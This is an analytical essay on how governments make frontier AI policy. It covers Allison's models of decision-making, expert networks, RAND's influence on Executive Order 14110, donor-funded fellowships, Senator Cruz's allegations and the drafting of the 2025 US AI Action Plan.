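# How governments make frontier AI policy: agencies, advisers and informal networks

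## Who makes policy inside a government, and how outsiders can know

Frontier AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders, agreements and working habits that governments use to deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It determines, for example, whether a government laboratory examines a new model before release and what the developer must tell the public about the model's risks. The field is only a few years old. Much of it depends on technical facts that few people in government know first-hand, so officials rely heavily on advice, often from people with a stake in the outcome.

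News reports tend to say that "the government decided" something, but people with quite different jobs shape the decision. The office of a president or prime minister can overrule nearly everyone, but its small staff has to cover every subject. Departments hold the legal powers and the money, and a commerce department and a defence department may want different things from the same technology. Technical bodies, such as the AI testing centres set up by the United States and the United Kingdom, employ people who understand the models but mostly cannot give orders to anyone. Outside advisers from universities, think tanks and AI companies supply facts, arguments and sometimes draft text. Ministers and officials also have personal contacts, such as an investor who has a minister's phone number or a former colleague who now works at an AI company. An organisation chart shows the departments and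 the technical bodies, but little of the rest.

Treating each country as a single actor with a single aim is often good enough for predicting whether two countries will sign a treaty. But explaining why a rule set one threshold instead of another, or why it came out in May instead of March, usually requires looking at how decisions were made inside the government.

### One crisis, explained three times

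*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968) is the best-known attempt to look inside a government. It explains one event three times, each time with different assumptions about who was acting. The event was the US naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, which President Kennedy ordered after a spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on the island. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, chose it because a government comes about as close as it can to acting like one person when a handful of men decide under the threat of nuclear war. If treating the government as one person leaves out a lot even in that case, it probably leaves out more in ordinary business.

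Most people start from what Allison called the rational policy model, which scholars now usually call the rational actor model. This unitary actor model treats the nation as one decision-maker with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would bring. Analysts using it explain an act by finding a goal that makes the act sensible. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two analysts at the RAND Corporation, used this approach to explain why Moscow had sent missiles to Cuba. They rejected the idea that the Soviets meant only to probe American intentions, because the Soviets were also installing longer-range missiles that cost more and were easier to spot. Allison granted that such reasoning is a productive shorthand. Its weakness is that an ingenious analyst can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour, including behaviour that came from muddle.

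His organisational process model starts from the fact that leaders can choose only among things their organisations already know how to do. Armies, navies and ministries follow standing procedures, so the best predictor of what one will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Leaders can interfere, but less often than one might expect. Franklin Roosevelt compared changing the Navy to punching a feather bed, which ends up just as it was before.

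The discovery of the missiles illustrates the model. On 4 October the committee that approved spy flights agreed to send a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. In those ten days, the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilot should go. The Defense Department wanted an officer in uniform in case the plane came down. The CIA replied that this was intelligence work, and that its own U-2s were better at evading missiles. The Air Force won, and one of its pilots then seems to have tried the flight in an Air Force plane and lost engine power, though Allison's only source for this was speculation by intelligence officials. After a second round of argument, Air Force pilots trained on the CIA's planes. A single decision-maker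 pursuing the national interest would probably not have spent the ten days this way.

Routine also shaped the options. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike that would hit the missiles and little else. The Air Force drew up a plan with as many as 500 sorties, which would also hit airports and storage depots, and the general in charge told Kennedy that he could guarantee no more than ninety per cent effectiveness from a surgical strike. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing would work. A week later, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days.

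Allison went further and argued that the Navy never carried out Kennedy's order to move its blockade line closer to Cuba. He inferred this from where sailors boarded a Lebanese freighter and how fast tankers travel, and he admitted that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative. It deserves less weight than the story of the spy flights.

The bureaucratic politics model focuses on the leaders of government organisations. They hold different jobs, disagree about what the country needs, and share power, so they bargain. A secretary of state, for example, is the president's personal adviser, the colleague of rival secretaries, the country's chief diplomat and the spokesman for thousands of career officials, and he cannot satisfy them all at once. The resulting policy is sometimes one faction's victory, but more often, Allison thought, it is something nobody intended. He compared this to a chess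 game. A spectator who sees only the board will assume that one player is moving the pieces to win. After several games, the spectator may begin to suspect that several players share a side, and that one of them gave up a knight with no gain for the side because the loss left his own rook as chief guardian of the palace.

Allison's models have long been used and often criticised. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argued that it is hard to tell what the organisational and political models each assume, and that the two overlap considerably. The spy flights illustrate this overlap, since Allison files the episode under organisational process even though its main event is a quarrel over bureaucratic territory. Bendor and Hammond also thought his model of a unitary actor was too easy to refute because it assumes complete information. A single rational decision-maker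 who is badly informed can act in puzzling ways, so a puzzling act does not by itself prove that a group made the decision.

Their most useful point for anyone studying agencies is the distinction between how many actors there are and how much they conflict. Agencies with identical goals can still fail to coordinate, because each sees a different part of the situation and somebody has to work out who should tell what to whom.

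Allison expanded the study into a book in 1971 and rewrote it with Philip Zelikow in 1999, after tapes of the White House meetings became available. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the old edition's conceptual problems unresolved. The models are probably best used as a list of places to look, not as theories that a case could confirm.

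### Experts, networks and timing

Allison gave people outside government a small place, as "ad hoc players" around the central circle. Later scholars gave them a larger one.

Hugh Heclo's *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978) challenged the then-common view that "iron triangles" ran American policy. In an iron triangle, a congressional committee, a government bureau and an interest group, each with something to gain, run a programme together and keep others out. Heclo called the idea "disastrously incomplete". He saw issue networks around the newer and more complicated subjects. These are loose sets of people, in and out of government, who know each other through a subject, come and go, and often care about it for reasons other than money. Nobody controls such a network, and its boundaries are unclear. People get in by mastering the debate, with or without formal training.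 Heclo's examples range from the vocal few at a local planning hearing to the renowned professor whom the White House quietly telephones for an opinion.

Networks also leave people out. When experts close to the conservation movement worked out the Carter administration's first energy proposal, they largely bypassed the people who worried about the wider economy, and last-minute amendments followed.

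Members of an issue network share knowledge but may agree on nothing. An epistemic community is a tighter group, which Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on international cooperation, defined as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical programme. Haas traced these experts' power to uncertainty. Ministers who do not understand a problem cannot work out their country's interest in it, so they turn to specialists. The specialists give them an interpretation of how some process works and how various actions would affect it, rather than raw data or a guess about a rival's intentions, and the ministers deduce their country's interests from that. If the experts also win posts in the administration, their view can persist after the circumstances that made it useful have passed.

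The same journal issue included cases on nuclear arms control and the ozone layer, in which experts framed the question before negotiations began. John Ikenberry's study of the economists who took part in the Anglo-American postwar settlement, also in the issue, was a limiting case, because it found that experts could agree only in areas at some distance from the political fight. How far Haas's argument applies to the specialists who advise governments on frontier models depends heavily on whether they form one epistemic community, or two or three that distrust each other.

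John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) added timing as a factor. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, he pictured policymaking as three streams: problems, policy ideas and politics. Occasionally a window opens, often briefly, in which someone can join the three and get an issue onto the agenda. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Because attention shifts to the next problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch, an existing proposal and the person who has it ready both have a large advantage.

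The anthropologist David Mosse studied what happens after a policy is made. *Is Good Policy Unimplementable?* (Mosse 2004) follows a development aid project in western India for more than ten years, as the official policies governing it changed. *Cultivating Development*, his book on the same research, describes staff whose actions depended on their organisations' needs and on maintaining relationships, rather than on policy. Yet Mosse found that they worked hardest of all at presenting whatever they did as authorised policy, because it was always in their interest to do so. He also concluded that the qualities that win a policy broad political support are the ones that make it hard to carry out.

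This warning is based on only one aid project, and testing an AI model differs from giving farming advice or providing village finance. The warning still applies to AI policy. An agency's report that it has implemented a national strategy is weak evidence that it has, because the agency would have every reason to write that report whether or not it had done so.

### Three tests of whether a government acts as one

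These theories yield three questions that one can put to any particular case.

1. Do agencies of one government act against each other?
2. Does the outcome depend on who drafted the text, or on who had access to the person deciding?
3. Does practice follow the published document?

If a government chose as one person would, the answers would be no, no and yes. Real cases tend to be mixed, and a government may look unified in the week of a signing ceremony but much less so three months later.

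Rivalry between agencies means that one blocks, delays or undoes another's work, as the Air Force and the CIA did over the U-2. A difference of opinion in a meeting is not enough, since even a single person has second thoughts. Bendor and Hammond distinguish agencies that want different things from agencies that merely fail to coordinate. The distinction matters because better communication may fix a failure to coordinate but will do little about conflicting aims. Outsiders can miss either problem. In Washington, agencies do much of their fighting before publication, during clearance, when each formally agrees to a text, so a final order that shows no conflict is weak evidence that there was none. The question of rivalry also arises under one-party rule. Scholars of China use the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to describe how ministries and local governments bargain beneath a single leadership.

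Testing a claim about the influence of drafting or access means asking whether the text would have come out differently if another official had written it and decided which comments went in. The most convincing evidence is a draft with a certain clause, followed by a meeting and then a draft without it. Even that can mislead, because people who seek access go to officials who already half agree with them. It helps to know whether others had asked for the same change and failed. The source of the claim also matters, since lobbyists and advisers like to be thought influential and their opponents tend to see them that way too.

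Outsiders who want to compare a government's practice with its documents need to know when things happened as well as what the documents say. A strategy may promise a review for which no one hires reviewers, and someone who reads only the strategy will wrongly assume the review took place. Officials may also do something for months before publishing a paper that authorises it, and someone who reads only the paper will wrongly think it caused the practice.

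### What outsiders can see, and how it misleads them

Nearly all of this policymaking happens in private. Outsiders learn about it through a few familiar kinds of sources, each biased in a roughly predictable direction.

Former officials' long exit interviews and memoirs are the richest source on who argued with whom, but some officials exaggerate their own part and others smooth over the quarrels. Allison noticed that Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, who had both served Kennedy, described the crisis meetings as rational deliberation among equals. He attributed this to a public belief that national security should be above politics, which makes "playing politics" with it a serious accusation. A former official who now works for an AI company, or who hopes to return to office, has further reasons to choose words carefully.

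Leaks come while a decision is still open, usually because the leaker wants to influence it. Someone may give a reporter a draft to kill the proposal, or to make it embarrassing to withdraw. The draft proves that the text existed on a certain day, but not how much support it had. Four unnamed "people familiar with the matter" may all come from the losing side of one argument, in which case their accounts are no stronger evidence than one person's.

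Emails, calendars and successive drafts that officials release under freedom-of-information laws, or hand over to a court, are useful because nobody wrote them for researchers. However, they tend to arrive late, with the most interesting parts redacted. Officials who expect disclosure also learn to use the telephone, and Heclo's quiet call to the professor would leave no written record. A calendar entry shows that two people met, but researchers need another source to learn what they said.

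Ministers and officials who testify before a parliament speak on the record and run a risk if they mislead it. But they also speak for their department, often from prepared answers, and serving officials seldom volunteer that another ministry is being obstructive, so outsiders learn little about rivalry between agencies from testimony. They learn more about whether practice matches official documents, because committee members can ask how many people an agency has hired and by what date.

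Interviewers can ask for reasons, which official papers often omit. But the people who agree to talk are not a random sample, they tend to remember events as more orderly than they were, and the anonymity that makes them frank also stops anyone else from checking their accounts. Observation avoids some of these problems. A researcher who spends months or years among people at work can compare what they say with what they do, and Mosse could see the gap between policy and practice because he followed one project for so long. But the hosts decide who gets in, and a researcher who depends on their goodwill may come to share their views. Hardly any researchers are allowed to observe work that involves weapons or intelligence.

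None of these sources is fully reliable. A claim is more credible when people with opposed interests give the same account, or when the speaker admits something uncomfortable.

### Interview research on AI: *Levers of Power*

*Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both the value and the limits of interview research on this subject. The paper uses "levers of power" to mean the channels through which a person can affect how an institution responds to events, from regulators and professional norms to personal relationships. Each participant filled in an online questionnaire that took about fifteen minutes, and the researchers then read the participant's professional work, although the subtitle describes the study as an ethnography, which normally implies long observation. The researchers wrote separate versions of the questionnaire for government,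 business, academia and civil society, tested the questions on two respondents, and adapted them to each person's post. Some questions asked for a rating from one to five, such as for the role of tradition in daily work. Others were open or nearly open, such as whether the respondent could go for a coffee or a walk with a superior who had the power to make major changes.

The twelve participants all worked in North America or Europe, and the researchers chose them because they had considerable power over the strategy of large institutions. The paper presents them as portraits with invented names and real quotations.

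Two of the portraits are of people in government. "Cameron", a senator and former entrepreneur, says he relies on interest groups because his job covers too many subjects for him to see all the nuances alone. He asks each group who disagrees with it and why, and he discounts its view if he later learns that it kept quiet about a major objection. Official records are unlikely to contain this kind of detail about how access works in one office. "Jaime" is a public servant in AI policy who prepares analysis for senior officials and sits in on government meetings as an observer. Jaime had the closest view of government work on AI of any respondent, but declined to answer most of the questions on ethical, political, safety and security grounds. Other researchers can expect the same, because the officials who know most about a live policy also have the most to lose by talking about it.

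Respondents' descriptions of themselves can also mislead. Almost everyone who answered said that stakeholders could contact them, including Jaime, who had asked for anonymity. Mackenzie and colleagues are not fully convinced, and note that the general public cannot reach most of these people.

The researchers say that they sought neither completeness nor statistical correlations, and that their findings may or may not generalise. They end with five hypotheses for others to test, including that informal methods of influence are gaining on formal ones and that informal influence remains "elitist and siloed". If true, both would bear directly on who has access. But their summary table lists the status of informal governance bodies as "inconclusive", and twelve questionnaires spread over four sectors could hardly have settled the matter. The researchers are fellows of the Aula Fellowship, a think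 tank that aims to open the conversation about AI to everyone, so a finding that influence is too closed suits them.

Interviews reveal more when researchers time them around an event and compare them with documents. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the council released its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards, and compares their answers with 49 documents from 19 states. The documents showed what officials had decided, but most of the evidence about the shortages of time, staff and knowledge they worked under came from the interviews. One member, for example, said the plan's drafters had paced some commitments to what the people below them could manage. Because the two rounds involved different people, the study cannot show whether any member's account changed once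 the plan was public.

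## Outside experts and the Biden administration's AI rules, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and this one covered subjects ranging from civil rights to government hiring. Section 4, which dealt with the dangers of frontier models, drew most of the accusations of outside influence because staff at RAND, a think tank with ties to the AI industry, had helped the White House with that section.

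### What section 4 required, and who wrote it

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry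 for national defence.

The order used computing power as a proxy for danger because nobody can be sure before training how dangerous a model will be. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

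Executive orders don't list their authors, so outsiders have to infer who wrote them, partly from the tasks the orders assign. This one gave coordinating work to the national security adviser, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (the White House science office) and the Office of Management and Budget. It put the Commerce Department in charge of the reporting scheme but required it to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence about the thresholds. All these offices had a stake in the text, but it is harder to tell which of them drafted section 4 and decided whose comments went in.

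The White House and the Department of Homeland Security may have bargained over the executive order's wording. A guest on ChinaTalk's podcast episode *AI Executive Order* suspected that the White House had "lost a few battles" with the department, because agencies would rather be asked to consider something than told to do it. The guest was guessing from the text, and had worked on legislation but never on an executive order.

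### RAND's part in the order

RAND is a nonprofit that runs four research centres for the federal government. Its president, Jason Matheny, and one of its senior scientists, Jeff Alstott, had both worked on the National Security Council and in the White House science office. Both made their proposals in public before the order appeared.

In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Six months later, the order used the same act to require reporting, but to the Commerce Department, whereas Matheny had been speaking about the Defense Department. He suggested a threshold of 10²⁷ "bit operations" for training runs. If a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, this is about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a little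 below the order's threshold.

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony to another Senate subcommittee on 19 September, Alstott (2023) suggested security requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the exact figure that appeared in the order six weeks later. He described this as several times more than any existing system had used.

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and others there had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and an opponent of the order, described both accounts in a letter to RAND dated 13 September 2024, which the committee published (Senate Commerce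 Committee, 2024). Matheny was less guarded at an internal meeting in October 2023, where he said that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. As head of RAND, Matheny had good reason to tell staff that their work mattered, but the spokesperson also agreed that RAND had contributed, so the dispute is only about how much.

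Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony, but the two texts, both public, do not support this well.

| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | Section 4 of the order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; the customer checks concern foreign customers |
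| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft | Developers report what protection they have |
| Independent assessors review frontier models, and unsafe ones can be held back from release | Developers report their own test results; no power to hold back a release |
| A safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and gene-making machines must know their customers | A framework to encourage screening, which federal research funders then make a condition of grants |
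| Screening of all synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length given |

The order took up five of Alstott's six subjects, usually in a weaker form. Its cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second was also ten times higher than he had suggested, equivalent to roughly 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023, which each performed about 10¹⁵. The order left out the most forceful proposal, a review that could stop a release. If RAND had written section 4 to suit itself, it would probably have included that power. Either someone in the government decided against it or the lawyers thought the Defense Production Act could not support it, and in both cases officials were choosing among RAND's ideas.

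The training threshold is the best evidence of influence on a particular clause, since the number is identical. But 10²⁶ is also the obvious round number for anyone who wants a rule that covers the next generation of models but no current ones. And if Alstott was already helping the White House in September, his testimony may have repeated a figure from its draft. Dated drafts would settle this, but Cruz was still asking RAND to explain its role nine months after Politico's report, which suggests that his committee did not have them.

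### The chip export rule of January 2025

The "new export controls" in Matheny's remark were probably the rules that tightened the administration's 2022 limits on selling powerful AI chips to China. CSET (2023), a think tank at Georgetown University, described the change in its newsletter of 26 October 2023, just after the administration made it.

The January 2025 rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was much broader. The Commerce Department issued it in the last days of Biden's term. It extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world, gave a small group of close allies easy access, set quotas for most other countries and kept the bar on China. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

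The evidence here is thinner than for section 4. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) notes that the news site Semafor had named Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who advised the Biden White House on AI, as one of the "key architects" of the administration's attempt to restrict chip exports. It adds that the AI company Anthropic urged the incoming Trump administration to keep the controls. Neither fact shows who influenced any particular clause. An "architect" may have drafted the rule, persuaded other agencies to support it or defended it in public, and a company can welcome a rule it did not help shape. The article also does not distinguish the controls on China from the 2025 rule, so readers can easily credit Buchanan with more of the later rule than the evidence supports.

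### Fellowships and staff loans

Outsiders also entered government as staff. The donor-funded Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known AI fellowship. It selects people with technical knowledge, trains them and pays their salaries while they work under the direction of a congressional office, agency or think tank. Many of these hosts offer their fellows permanent jobs when the fellowship ends.

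Most of the criticism has been about Horizon's funding. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and is associated with effective altruism, a movement with many members who believe that badly managed AI could cause a catastrophe.

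In October 2023 Politico reported on this network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the findings in a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Critics mainly worried that the fellows would steer Washington towards licensing AI models. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench a few large companies because only they could cope with it.

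The foundation's reply is preserved in The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile to it. Mike Levine, a spokesman, said that Open Philanthropy and Horizon were separate and denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. He acknowledged that Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, and remained so until they had a legal entity that could pay the fellows directly. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization".

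A fellow has no formal authority, but a senator or official who covers dozens of subjects depends on whoever reads the technical material and chooses what to pass on. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow while his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's were jointly writing letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to write it. The fellow might have given Banks the idea, or Banks might have sought out such a fellow because he already wanted to keep chips from China.

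The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. One fellow, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, researched how those controls might reduce risks from AI and biology. A person close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thinks the arrangement is improper because fellows work on policies in which their funders have an interest.

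Outside experts often enter the executive branch under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities, nonprofits and certain other bodies lend employees to federal agencies temporarily under a written agreement. The lender generally keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse it. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, as Senator Ted Cruz pointed out in a letter of 1 July 2024 released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

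Other donors used the practice before AI safety donors did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff. Schmidt was also a heavy investor in AI companies.

### What Cruz alleged and what the documents showed

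Cruz sent his July 2024 letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation. He noted that the executive order directed agencies to take more than 100 actions. In April the White House announced that they had completed everything due within 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suggested that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. He did not address the possibility that some of the completed actions may have amounted to very little. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to hold back their competitors.

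The evidence in Senator Cruz's letter was weaker than his conclusion. For its claims about who paid whom, the letter cites Politico and the New York Post without independently confirming their reporting. The Senate Commerce Committee published it under the headline *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, but the funding cases in the letter involve the philanthropy of two rich men, Schmidt and Moskovitz. Cruz also named two officials who had worked in industry, which is a different kind of tie from having an outsider pay their current salaries. Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI before joining the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council had worked at Google DeepMind.

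In his September letter to RAND, Cruz went further and called section 4 a plan to control speech. The reporting clause mostly covers model training, security and weapons. Its closest link to speech is one item on testing whether a model could be used to "influence real or virtual events". Cruz's claims about RAND's connections had more support. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, and Matheny had sat on Horizon's board and on the trust that oversees Anthropic. Later in 2024, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations trying to influence US AI policy should have registered as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024). He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit.

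In April 2026, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published new documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They concern an earlier period, when Matheny, the founder of CSET, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought in Buchanan, then one of CSET's leading staff, on loan from Georgetown to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding.

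The documents show one member of a small circle hiring another into the White House, which is good evidence of access. They weaken the claim that a billionaire was paying for White House staff, at least in Buchanan's case, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary and benefits every month. As the Washington Examiner reports them, the documents contain nothing about the drafting of the 2023 order or the 2025 chip rule. The Examiner also cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them.

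Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed the 1970 law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

### Whether government had anywhere else to look

These replies rest on the argument that few people understood frontier models, hardly any of them worked for the government, and officials had to borrow them or do without. The hiring figures partly support this. The White House counted 150 recruits across the whole government six months after the order, and the Commerce Department was still asking Congress for 33 more posts for AI research, standards and testing.

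The government also had its own ways to bring in outside experts. Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024) describes one that the order had called for, a federal programme that brings people in from the private sector for a year. But there were only eleven fellows, and they arrived in June 2024, too late to help write a rule on frontier models in the autumn of 2023. Their main task was to help agencies use AI.

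The government had some AI expertise of its own, so "no other source" is an overstatement, but that expertise was limited and came late. This scarcity explains why the White House wanted outside help, but not why the help came so often from organisations with the same donor. The most likely reason is that Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk for years when few others would, so it had funded a disproportionate share of the people who had thresholds and legal mechanisms ready in 2023. Under Kingdon's account of policy windows, those people would have had a large advantage even if nobody had set out to capture the White House.

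### An ethnography of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who had met at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, published an ethnographic study of this circle in 2024. They argue that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism and a concern with human extinction, have become one "AI safety epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

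The career advice matters most for policy. The study opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads about the risks of AI, finds the forums and takes a job at an AI company. The same path could instead lead to a fellowship in a congressional office. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community has a lasting voice in the debate because its members are spread across industry, universities and policy organisations.

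However, none of the four activities takes place inside a government, so the study can help explain why people in different organisations arrived at similar ideas, but it cannot show that any official adopted one. It also deliberately excludes the researchers usually grouped under "AI ethics", who stress present harms such as discrimination and often distrust the safety community. Those researchers also had input into the order, which covers civil rights and workers at length.

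Haas's definition of an epistemic community fits RAND's leaders and their allies fairly well, because they shared beliefs about the danger and a practical programme for dealing with it. It fits Horizon's fellows less well if they disagree as much as the person close to Horizon said. The fellows look more like one of Heclo's issue networks, whose members need not agree.

Haas also expected such a community to share standards for judging evidence, which matter to officials who cannot check the experts' claims themselves. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication or an outside audit of its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but officials who rely on this expertise should probably not assume that someone else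 has checked it.

### Repeal, and what remained

Two RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress passed no such law. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration replaced it with its AI Action Plan that July. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the chip rule, days before most of it would have taken effect. Neither repeal needed approval from Congress, so the new administration could undo any influence outsiders had had on the two texts. The older controls on China were separate regulations and stayed in place.

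The testing institute that the Biden administration had set up alongside the order outlasted it. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it and $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Fortune (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that this still left CAISI with less money than its counterparts abroad.

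The people and the routes into government also lasted. Pirate Wires traced Biden's senior AI officials and found that most went to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. The 1970 law on staff loans is still in force. In January 2026, TechCongress, another fellowship, placed technologists with members of Congress from both parties, including Republican Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota and Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York.

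## Writing the 2025 US AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed his own, which gave three officials about six months to write an "AI Action Plan": the national security adviser, the White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to run the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A week after the plan came out, Kratsios said in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that Trump's advisers had debated during the transition whether they needed another AI strategy, and decided they wanted actions agencies could start at once.

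The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. It makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects from chip exports to the electricity grid. Those on frontier models are mostly about testing. For example, the plan recommends that CAISI evaluate American and foreign models for national security risks, and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about how officials wrote the plan because its main drafter, Dean Ball, has spoken publicly about it. Ball, a think-tank researcher with a newsletter on AI, joined OSTP as a senior policy adviser in April 2025 and left in August. He then described the work in a long interview with Statecraft (*How to Write the AI Action Plan*), an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*). He was describing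 his own work, and both interviewers were friendly to him. The Statecraft interviewer plays on a trivia team with him, and the podcast's host thought he was perhaps the best person the administration could plausibly have picked. His accounts are most useful where he admits that something went badly or that he did not get what he wanted.

### An office that can only advise

Ball says OSTP has "no formal power". It controls no other agency's budget, and few decisions have to pass through it. It had 25 or 30 staff when he left, while former employees told him it had about 150 under Biden. Congress sets its small budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits. Senator Cruz attacked such arrangements under Biden, and they evidently continued under Trump.

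Most White House offices can likewise advise agencies but not give them orders. The exceptions are the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy, and the Office of Management and Budget. According to Ball, staff in the other offices gain influence by having, or seeming to have, a mandate from the president and by being useful to busy people. Ball had the mandate. He also asked OSTP veterans from every administration since Clinton's second term how they had gained influence, and he visited the agencies in person at one adviser's suggestion. He had expected to need a grander title but found that nobody cared. He said the White House chief of staff looks about ten days ahead, so people who could explain AI at short notice got into meetings.

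### What the public comments contributed

In February, before Ball arrived, the White House asked the public what the plan should contain. More than 10,000 people and organisations answered. Just Security, a legal website, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks among the respondents, and Kratsios recalled letters from Hollywood stars.

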